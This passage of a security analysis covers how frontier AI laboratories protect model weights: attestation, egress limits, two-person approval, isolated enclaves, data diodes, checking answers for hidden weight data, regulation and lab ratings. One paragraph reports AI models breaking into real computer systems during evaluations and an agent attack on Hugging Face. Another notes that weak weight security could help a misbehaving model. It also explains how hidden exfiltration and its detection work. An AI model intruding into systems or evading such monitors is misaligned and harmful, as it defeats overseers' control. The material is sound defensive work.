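OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version is less convincing, because it runs on an ordinary computer with made-up attestation evidence. Its 91 tests check the logic of the exchange but not the verification of GPU signatures. A laboratory would have to test the system on the machines it plans to use before trusting it with a model.

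### People with physical access

The design is weakest against attackers with physical access to the server. In 2025, university researchers showed that such attackers could defeat some of the protections on current Intel and AMD processors and, in some cases, produce false attestations that looked genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

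The makers' reply fits the industry's own definition of the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to reduce a platform owner's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". That standard may be enough against a dishonest technician at a cloud company, who would risk a job and a prison sentence for one customer's data. It is much weaker for a frontier model, because a state could consider the model worth an expensive operation.

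A laboratory cannot detect this kind of attack remotely because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. An attacker with one extracted key could use it to vouch for their own machine without returning to the data centre. The key service can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips on a register like Apple's, and only over a connection from each chip's expected location. Neither check is complete, but together they would make an extracted key harder to use elsewhere.

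At SL4 and SL5, RAND expects the trusted execution environment to include protection against physical attack. A processor whose maker excludes such attacks from its threat model does not meet that requirement by itself, so a laboratory aiming for those levels also needs guards, cameras and locked enclosures around the machines. The partner normally controls these. Attestation greatly reduces how far the laboratory has to trust its partner's software and remote administrators, but the laboratory still depends on the partner to keep people away from the hardware.

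### Dedicated hardware for weights

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which AI security work mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and the secure weight module came eighth. The module is a proposed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside one tamper-resistant case.

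The argument for a separate device is that today's trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The device would have no operating system and could carry out only the operations that inference needs. It would store the weights in memory that can be written only once, and prompts and answers in a separate memory. Fixed circuits between the two would perform the calculation without providing any way to copy the weights out. A separate monitor would check that the chip was running only inference, and the case would detect intrusion and erase the keys.

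Such a device would have prevented the kind of failure NEAR AI suffered, because it would have no general-purpose software for an attacker to take over. Its simplicity might also let engineers prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors.

Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would by itself take 18 months to four years to develop. They suggest that the module should slow a model down by less than 10 per cent. Chip makers have a reason to hesitate, because a chip that can perform only today's operations could become useless if laboratories change how their models work.

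The module would still have to answer questions, and an attacker who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model. The researchers suggest that the module could return less information with each answer, add a little random noise or monitor questions for suspicious patterns. They regard the problem as unsolved for many uses. Some of them work for Irregular, which could profit if the industry adopts the paper's wider recommendations, although RAND had independent reviewers check for that bias.

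A secure data center might be available sooner than a secure chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites designed for SL5 that would only run finished models. RAND judges that they could be built with proven technology. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts, use one-way data links and verify the most sensitive components mathematically. In its 2024 study, RAND had considered SL5 out of reach. The newer proposal probably looks feasible because it is much narrower in scope, with sites that would run fixed software, have few outside connections and allow very few people near the machines.

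A frontier laboratory could not run its ordinary business under those restrictions, because it updates its software constantly and serves customers over the internet. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory might also use one for a model it considers too dangerous to release, since such a model would have few users and need few connections.

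## Segmentation and limits on outbound data: keeping weights inside a controlled network

Attestation keeps the weights away from unapproved machines, but approved machines still have to hold them in readable form. If an intruder takes over the approved software, as happened at NEAR AI, the remaining defence is the network around the machine. A laboratory can use segmentation to put these machines in a network with few exits, and egress limits to slow the data leaving through them.

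### How the size of the weights helps

Limiting outbound traffic can slow the theft of model weights because the files are large, whereas no practical limit will keep in something as short as a password. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A 2 TB model (16 trillion bits) takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

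| Copy | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 GB a day | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training checkpoint | 14 TB | 3 hours | 140 days | 3.5 years |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 20 days | 185 days |
| The same weights, compressed as far as Kimi K3's | 0.56 TB | 7 minutes | 6 days | 52 days |
| Compressed 70-billion-parameter model | 40 GB | 32 seconds | 10 hours | 4 days |

Anthropic announced its own egress limits in May 2025 and described them as a way to turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. Such a limit works only if the defenders find the intruder before the copy is complete, so a laboratory can calculate the limit from how quickly it detects intruders. If it expects to find an intruder within 30 days, and the smallest copy worth stealing is 0.56 TB, the limit has to be below about 19 GB a day, or 1.7 megabits per second.

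The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. A hundred exits that each allow 1 megabit per second would together let an intruder copy out the 2 TB model in under two days. The equipment that enforces the limit has to be separate from the machines it restricts, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit that runs on that server.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give an economic reason to slow the theft of weights. If a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. This argument is reasonable for a thief who wants to compete with the laboratory, but not for one who wants a dangerous capability, for the reason Nevo gave.

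### What has to leave anyway

A limit of 19 GB a day is hard to keep only when a laboratory has to send out large files. Releasing the 2 TB model to ten data centres means sending 20 TB, which would take 200 days even at 100 GB a day. Training can require even more. A laboratory that sends a complete 14 TB checkpoint to outside storage four times a day sends 56 TB daily, or 560 times the 100 GB limit.

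The laboratory can solve the checkpoint problem by putting the storage inside the controlled network, but it must then buy and guard that storage. For releases, it can keep a separate fast route that it opens only for approved transfers. That route becomes the most valuable target in the network, because a thief who can open it does not need the slow exits. The effectiveness of the limit therefore depends on the rules about who may open the fast route.

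The network also has to send answers to customers. Text is compact, at about four bytes per token, but a service that produces 100 billion tokens a day still sends out 400 GB. If the limit allows that much, an intruder who used all of it could take the 2 TB model in five days, or the compressed version in about a day and a half. A service that also produces images and video would need a much higher limit.

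Compression makes it harder to protect weights by limiting outbound data, because they can leak as a smaller file, like the reduced-precision copy in the Mistral leak. A laboratory that calculates its limit from the full-size file will set it several times too high.

These difficulties probably explain why the experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed strongly about output limits. A very tight limit can work for a research cluster with a few hundred users but would shut down a popular chatbot.

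### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

The same study recommended that laboratories keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces that everyone else uses to access the model. An egress limit depends on all of these measures. It protects only the copies behind it, so an attacker could avoid it by stealing a forgotten copy from an ordinary file server.

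A hardened interface accepts a short list of requests, such as "run this prompt" or "score the model on this test", and has no command for reading the weight file. This is enough for most staff, but some researchers study the numbers a model computes as it runs, which take up a lot of space. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, one token yields about 3.3 MB. A study of a million tokens would yield 3.3 TB, more than the weights. Such an analysis has to run inside the network that holds the weights and export only a summary, such as a chart and a few tables.

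Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes plans from October 2024 for research tools that give no direct access to model weights and for fake weights to serve as decoys.

### Anthropic's egress limits and two-person approval

Anthropic introduced its egress limits with the model Claude Opus 4, as part of more than 100 new security controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits also made unusual traffic easier to spot, because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why. A later step might be to move the weights to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network.

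The same report describes Anthropic's two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Nevo's example of 50 employees shows the benefit of requiring a second person's approval. The chance that at least one of them would steal the weights is about 64 per cent, but the chance that at least two would is only about 26 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. The benefit shrinks if the second person approves requests without reading them, which is likely if there are dozens a day. Good research tools also help by reducing the number of requests.

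This kind of approval applies to people, but the servers that run Claude for customers have to load the weights at any hour with nobody present. An intruder who controls one of those servers therefore does not need a colleague's approval. Egress limits still restrict how much data the intruder can send out, which is a good reason to have both controls.

Outside partners are a weaker point. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, and its published list includes code review by several people, logical separation, audit logs and approval for access. The list does not mention egress limits, but it may be incomplete. Weights would be easier to steal from a partner's data centre without these limits.

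It is hard to tell how much the limits have progressed since 2025. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The detailed goals are now in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and the company has removed some details from the public version to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers. That is reasonable, since a published limit would help a thief plan, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the limits are still preliminary.

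### The isolated network in the draft SL5 standard

The most demanding public plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier laboratories, government and data centre companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

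It describes one network inside another. The outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, though it can join several of the laboratory's own sites. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or research on the model's internals. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that need quick changes to code run in the outer network, without the weights.

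Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outbound data rate. The draft gives no figure for the cap, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory is defending against, but it suggests ways to work within a low one. An enclave can summarise results before sending them, or remove the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It can also have the protected model write only a high-level plan, which weaker models in the outer network then carry out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a laboratory where this isn't true will need other controls.

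Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer that exceeds the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, in practice a drive carried by a courier. For a finished model, this causes little delay. A courier who takes five hours to deliver a 2 TB drive moves data at almost 900 megabits per second. The drive could be lost or stolen on the way, so the laboratory should send the encryption key separately and keep it from the courier.

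The rule could severely hamper training across several sites. The sites have to combine what they have learned, normally after every step or every few steps, and a courier might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible under the rule. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange their corrections to the weights once a day by physical media. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, they could relax the rule. They have asked for evidence on the security of such links and for ideas about training without them.

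The answer will strongly affect whether laboratories adopt the standard, because a company that already trains across several sites would have to abandon or rebuild that setup. A laboratory that trains at one site could accept the rule much more easily.

The draft also extends two-person approval to any operation on the weights, and at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. This is stronger than an approval button because an administrator who takes over the approval software still lacks the other half of the key.

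These measures are meant for models that do not serve the public. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, whose model is worth more internally than as a product. The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a laboratory that wants to sell access to the same model would need a different design for the copies that serve customers.

### One-way data links

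RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres allows traffic in and out but controls its direction with data diodes, which are one-way links. A typical diode is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an intruder cannot reverse the link by changing a setting.

This makes a diode well suited to loading a model. The laboratory can send 2 TB into the protected area over a fast link, and a thief inside cannot use that link to send data out. But ordinary network software does not work over a diode, because it waits for the receiver to confirm each batch of data. The sender has to add extra data that lets the receiver repair small errors, or send the file more than once. The receiver can then check the finished file against its signed hash.

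A diode that points outwards lets the protected area send security logs to a monitoring team, and nobody can use that link to get in. But it doesn't limit how much data leaves, so it needs an egress limit as well.

Answers to customers' prompts must also leave the site, and RAND proposes mathematically verified rules for what may pass between the site's separate parts. A laboratory could also use diodes outside the full design, for example to deliver models to an ordinary data centre. But such a data centre has many other connections, and a single two-way link that bypasses the diode would undo its benefit.

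### Checking answers for leaked weights

An intruder who controls the server running a model also controls the answers it sends and might hide pieces of the weights in them. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect this that relies on a laboratory's ability to rerun its model's computations.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one with the help of a random number. That number comes from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have picked. The check has four steps:

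1. A gateway between the model and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed, and which version of the model and code produced the answer.
2. An isolated verification server chooses some of these records at random.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and recomputes which token should have appeared at each position.
4. It scores the differences, and the security team investigates if they are too large.

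Honest answers do not match perfectly because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they handle at once. In these experiments, this left about 2 per cent of tokens with more than one honest choice. The server therefore estimates how likely each token is to be honest. The researchers used the tokens that would pass to calculate an upper limit on how much hidden information could get through.

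The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, it limited undetected hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic takes about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. At the same rate, the 2 TB model would take over 400 days, but the 0.56 TB version only about 110.

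The check takes fairly little computing. The server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating them one by one. Checking 1 per cent of all answers would then add well under 1 per cent to the computing bill. If an intruder has altered 1 per cent of answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The laboratory would want to find many more altered answers before accusing anyone, since unaltered answers also contain odd tokens. For the same chance of including at least 100, it needs a sample of 12,460, which is still a tiny share of a large service's traffic.

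The 200-fold figure depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has not taken over the verification server.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, or influence the random numbers.
- The weights have no other way out.

Taking over one server is much easier than defeating all of these, so the method would make theft harder. But an intruder who controls the inference servers might reach the verification server by the same route. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting the verification server with different hardware, a separate team or a trusted execution environment. That server also needs its own copy of the weights, which adds to the copies a laboratory has to guard, but its outbound connection can be very narrow because it only has to report a verdict.

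The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject. The researchers expect their method to extend to it, though some versions would leave more room for hidden data. The check also does not hinder someone who trains an imitation on the model's honest answers, because those answers contain no hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues say the method cannot protect weights on its own. It would fit best behind an egress limit, where it makes the traffic that the limit has to allow much less useful to a thief.

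### Heavy traffic inside a training cluster

Segmentation usually relies on inspecting what passes between the parts of a network, which is difficult in a training cluster. Suppose two halves of a cluster each train a copy of the trillion-parameter model on different data. After each step, they must combine their gradients, and at two bytes per weight, each half sends the other 2 TB. If a step takes 20 seconds, that is 100 GB every second, as much as the egress limit in the earlier examples allows in a day. A firewall that read all of it would slow the training. In many clusters, one machine can also write directly into another's memory, bypassing the operating system, where security software normally runs.

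The cluster has a second network for management, which engineers use to restart machines and update their built-in software. It carries little data but reaches almost every machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that operators start from an established set of US government controls for high-impact systems, then document where these two kinds of network need additional or different controls.

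One reply to the objection is to draw the boundary around the whole cluster and not limit the fast traffic inside it. The draft SL5 standard does this for an enclave, letting gradients move freely between processors in the same building and applying the cap only at the edge. Inside the enclave, processors must prove their identity to each other before they exchange data, and the hardware encrypts what they send, so a machine secretly attached to the network would receive nothing useful.

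This answers the objection for outsiders who tap the network, but only partly for an intruder inside approved software, who can read whatever that software can. A laboratory can limit the loss by training different models in separate enclaves, so that one break-in exposes one model. It then loses some flexibility, because it can't lend idle processors to another project without moving them across a boundary. This answer also fails when training spans several sites, because the heaviest traffic then has to cross the network boundary.

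### When isolation exists only on paper

All these designs assume that the isolated part is in fact isolated. In 2026 the evaluation firm Irregular, which co-wrote the inference design in the previous section, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models in an environment that should have had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that by its own account the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but the delay is useful for setting an egress limit. To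 keep the 0.56 TB copy from leaving within 90 days, the limit would have to be about 6 GB a day, a third of what a 30-day assumption allows. A laboratory can find this kind of mistake early and cheaply by having a machine inside the isolated network try to reach an outside address every few minutes and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

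## What laws and standards require, and how laboratories measure up

Most of the controls in the earlier sections are optional. European and American laws now require the largest AI developers to say how they protect their model weights, or to protect them "adequately", but let developers choose most of the measures. Stricter requirements come from voluntary standards and from laboratories' own policies, which they can change.

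### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The security duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the maker to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and an explanatory passage mentions weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as things to secure. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

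The Act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

A company that signs the code must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any others it should expect, and then put in place enough protection to stop them. For weights, the measures include keeping a register of every device and location that stores them and encrypting them in storage and in transit. The company must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt.

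The code therefore covers transfers, and a complete register would list the copy on a partner's server as well as the laboratory's own copies. But these duties fall on the model's maker, so the laboratory has to pass them on by contract to a training-data supplier like Mercor, unless the supplier makes such models itself.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

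Unlike RAND's scale, that wording covers tampering as well as theft. It has no separate rule for vendors. It also sets no minimum level of protection, so a laboratory with modest protections could comply by describing them accurately and keeping them in place. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, about half a per cent of what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Security specialists worry most about a foreign intelligence service copying a model and using it quietly, but the laboratory might not have to report that as a critical safety incident. The European code's reporting rule is much stricter because it covers the breach itself.

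New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the laboratories' own safety frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. That probably explains why legislators asked for published frameworks and did not prescribe a security level.

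### The draft NIST guide and RAND's SL3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to AI data centre security, SP 800-239, in the summer of 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein summarises it in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The guide is voluntary for private companies, and NIST took comments until 25 September.

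NIST compares an AI data centre with a traditional supercomputing site and looks for gaps in its protection. The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, but focuses mostly on operators. It recommends closely monitoring the gateway through which requests reach a model, giving each user and program only the access they need, and requiring a human decision before a model goes into production. It also discusses confidential computing, which uses the trusted execution environments described earlier. NIST warns that when training spans several sites, attackers could intercept traffic on public high-speed networks. The draft SL5 standard would avoid this risk by banning such links between weight enclaves.

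NIST's draft describes how attackers might compromise hardware, software, datasets and ready-made models before they reach the data centre, but it leaves the supply chain to a related initiative. Staff, buildings, power and cooling are also outside its scope, so an operator could follow every recommendation and still have little guidance on the contractor who maintains its cooling system.

Wiley Rein expects SP 800-239 to matter more than its voluntary status suggests. Federal contractors already have to follow an earlier NIST catalogue of security controls, and some federal purchases must follow NIST's guide to supply chain risk. If the government also wrote SP 800-239 into its contracts, cloud companies that want federal business would have to comply. Laboratories that rent from these companies might benefit, provided the companies used the same protections for all their customers.

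The SL3 standard set out by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND requires far more of suppliers, whose security must match the laboratory's own, but it covers only the theft of weights. Adopting SL3 is voluntary and, unlike a company seeking a formal security certificate, a laboratory has no regulator to confirm that it meets the standard. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a supplier's security matches the laboratory's, particularly if the supplier refuses them access.

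### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic organised the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its own scale, which does not correspond to RAND's. The ASL-3 security standard introduced Anthropic's egress limits.

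Version 2.2 also narrowed that standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why. ASL-3 addressed the danger that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to help make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic also said that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

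The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because having few possible thieves lowers the chance of a theft without reducing the damage from one. One employee is enough, and a single leaked copy can reach many people, as Meta's LLaMA did. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the more likely route.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. They call for SL4 at two points:

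- when a model could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to design new biological or chemical weapons;
- when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when automation had helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Under the recommendations for automated research, theft should also not significantly help even attackers backed by top-tier states. SL4 is surprisingly low for that goal, because RAND reserves SL5 for the most capable states' top-priority operations, and a model that could replace a frontier laboratory's research staff would be an obvious target for one. The requirement is somewhat flexible, since Anthropic wants it adjusted to the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible safety agreement.

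In the same recommendations, Anthropic calls for much stricter controls on insiders at this stage, which should restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. On suppliers, it recommends controlling outside applications and software updates centrally as a precaution against opportunistic theft. A few months after Anthropic published that advice, Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through outside business software. The policy also has a designated officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

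Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it had clear evidence that it alone would soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors had strong protections, it would match them or wait. In most other situations it leaves the decision open, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

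Outsiders have limited ways to check any of this. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with sensitive details removed. It must submit a report to outside experts in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its security works.

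### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires stronger security once a model's dangerous capabilities reach the level it calls High. The controls cover secure development and the supply chain, among other areas. At the next level, Critical, the framework requires protections during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) instead recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous capability.

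| Company | Security it calls for | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | ASL-3 or better for itself; about SL4 for the industry at higher abilities | No promise to reach SL4 alone |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Its own controls for High models; safeguards during development for Critical ones | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
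| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | From about SL2 for help with weapons to about SL4 for automated AI research | Treats the levels as recommendations whose value depends on the rest of the field |

All three companies tie security to what the model can do, which is sensible because weaker models are less worth stealing. But a laboratory can discover a dangerous ability in a few days of testing, while new buildings, hardware and supplier contracts take years. If the laboratory starts upgrading its security only when a model crosses the threshold, the weights will already be in a system built for a lower level of security.

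All three also make some allowance for competitors' actions. OpenAI's clause permits a change in response to a rival, but OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's allowance is built more deeply into its policy, because the entire stricter column applies to the industry. In each case, one careless competitor could weaken everyone else's reasons to spend more on security.

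### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Its sources for the ratings were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the story and got no immediate reply from either company. The fullest secondary account is Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

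Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has since examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". That is a firmer judgement than "at or just below".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of any precise rating. An outsider can study published policies, past breaches and what former staff say, but cannot test an egress limit or read the rules on a key server, so the reviewers might have missed good protections or serious gaps. The objection is much weaker against the broader finding that Anthropic is not ready for state attackers, because Anthropic has said so itself. According to Faisal, its August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new chains of zero-days, as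 "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report also said that no frontier developer could meet that standard.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the security of model weights among the barriers meant to stop its models from doing harm. A gap in that security could therefore help a misbehaving model as well as a thief.

The other secondary reports mostly agree, but they differ in ways that change the meaning. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies "below" level 3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. Without the word "just" before "below", a reader could take that to include level 1. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), puts them at the third level or slightly below. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points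 out that the level describes the laboratories, not particular models. It credits RAND only with writing the standard, whereas Anthropic's objection implies that RAND also did the reviews.

They also differ on a related story about encryption. Mehta reports that both companies had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. Faisal describes a National Security Agency warning that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, and ynet adds that American officials saw no immediate or widespread danger. Mehta claims more than the other two accounts support. Even if only the cautious version is true, states have another reason to break in, and a mathematical discovery is small enough to pass through any egress limit.

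Faisal explains that level 3 keeps out crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. That describes a laboratory that has reached level 3, but one just below it fully meets only level 2, which is not designed to stop crime syndicates. The missing protections might be minor, or they might involve suppliers, where level 3 is hardest to meet and where Cathedral got in. A laboratory "just below level 3" could have excellent internal security and one weak vendor, which a crime syndicate would look for.

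Two earlier estimates agree with the *Financial Times*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, put frontier companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, put most of them at level 2 or 3. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the people making such estimates rely on much the same public evidence.

### How fast to prepare for state attackers

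Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories spend too little on security given how dangerous they say their products are. Mehta quotes her as saying that they should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants security to improve faster, but told the newspaper that this could slow the development of models, because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information.

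Security measures differ greatly in how much they slow research. Revoking old credentials, narrowing vendors' access and requiring hardware keys take researchers a few minutes a day at most. Protected hardware causes longer delays. If the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured held for a whole cluster, a 90-day training run would take 10 to 13 days longer. An isolated network would slow research the most, because researchers could no longer try a new package or move a large file whenever they wanted. The argument that security would slow research too much is therefore reasonable for SL5 and parts of SL4, but it is a weak justification for falling short of SL3, which does not require an isolated network.

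Laboratories can also accept some delay when they choose to. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson describes a delayed release, but an EconoTimes headline refers to the next pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The difference matters for weight security because finished weights awaiting release remain in the existing system, where they could be stolen, while delaying training avoids creating new ones in the meantime.

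Even with enough money and time, companies may not be able to protect model weights from a state on their own. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that the highest level of security would need help from the national security community, as RAND had concluded two years earlier. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist knowledge with the companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues for a public-private partnership, on the grounds that SL5 could take five years of research and that no company has a commercial reason to pay for it. The SL5 Task Force hopes to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

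Laboratories have started to hire people with some of this expertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI hiring from the CIA. Former officers know how states plan such operations, but they lose access to current secret reports when they leave, so hiring them only partly replaces government help. Anthropic has also begun two "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. These efforts do not justify waiting for the government before fixing ordinary weaknesses.

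Google DeepMind says in its framework that some security levels make sense only if the whole field adopts them. If several laboratories have equally dangerous models, a thief can take whichever is easiest to steal. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its industry-wide recommendations, warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

A calculation shows how strong the argument is. Suppose three laboratories have equivalent models, each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. Suppose also that better security cuts a laboratory's chance to 2 per cent.

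| Who improves security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 49% |
| One laboratory | 37% |
| All three | 6% |

If only one laboratory pays the full cost, the world's risk falls by only about a quarter, and by less if a thief who fails there tries harder elsewhere. On these figures, Google is right that most of the gain comes from laboratories acting together.

The result changes if one laboratory has a model that no other can match. It can then cut the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent by improving its own security, without any agreement with others. Frontier laboratories often believe they are ahead in something, and a newly trained model is worth most to a thief in the months before competitors catch up. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead suits this case, but it applies only to models that can automate AI research, and only if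 Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one.

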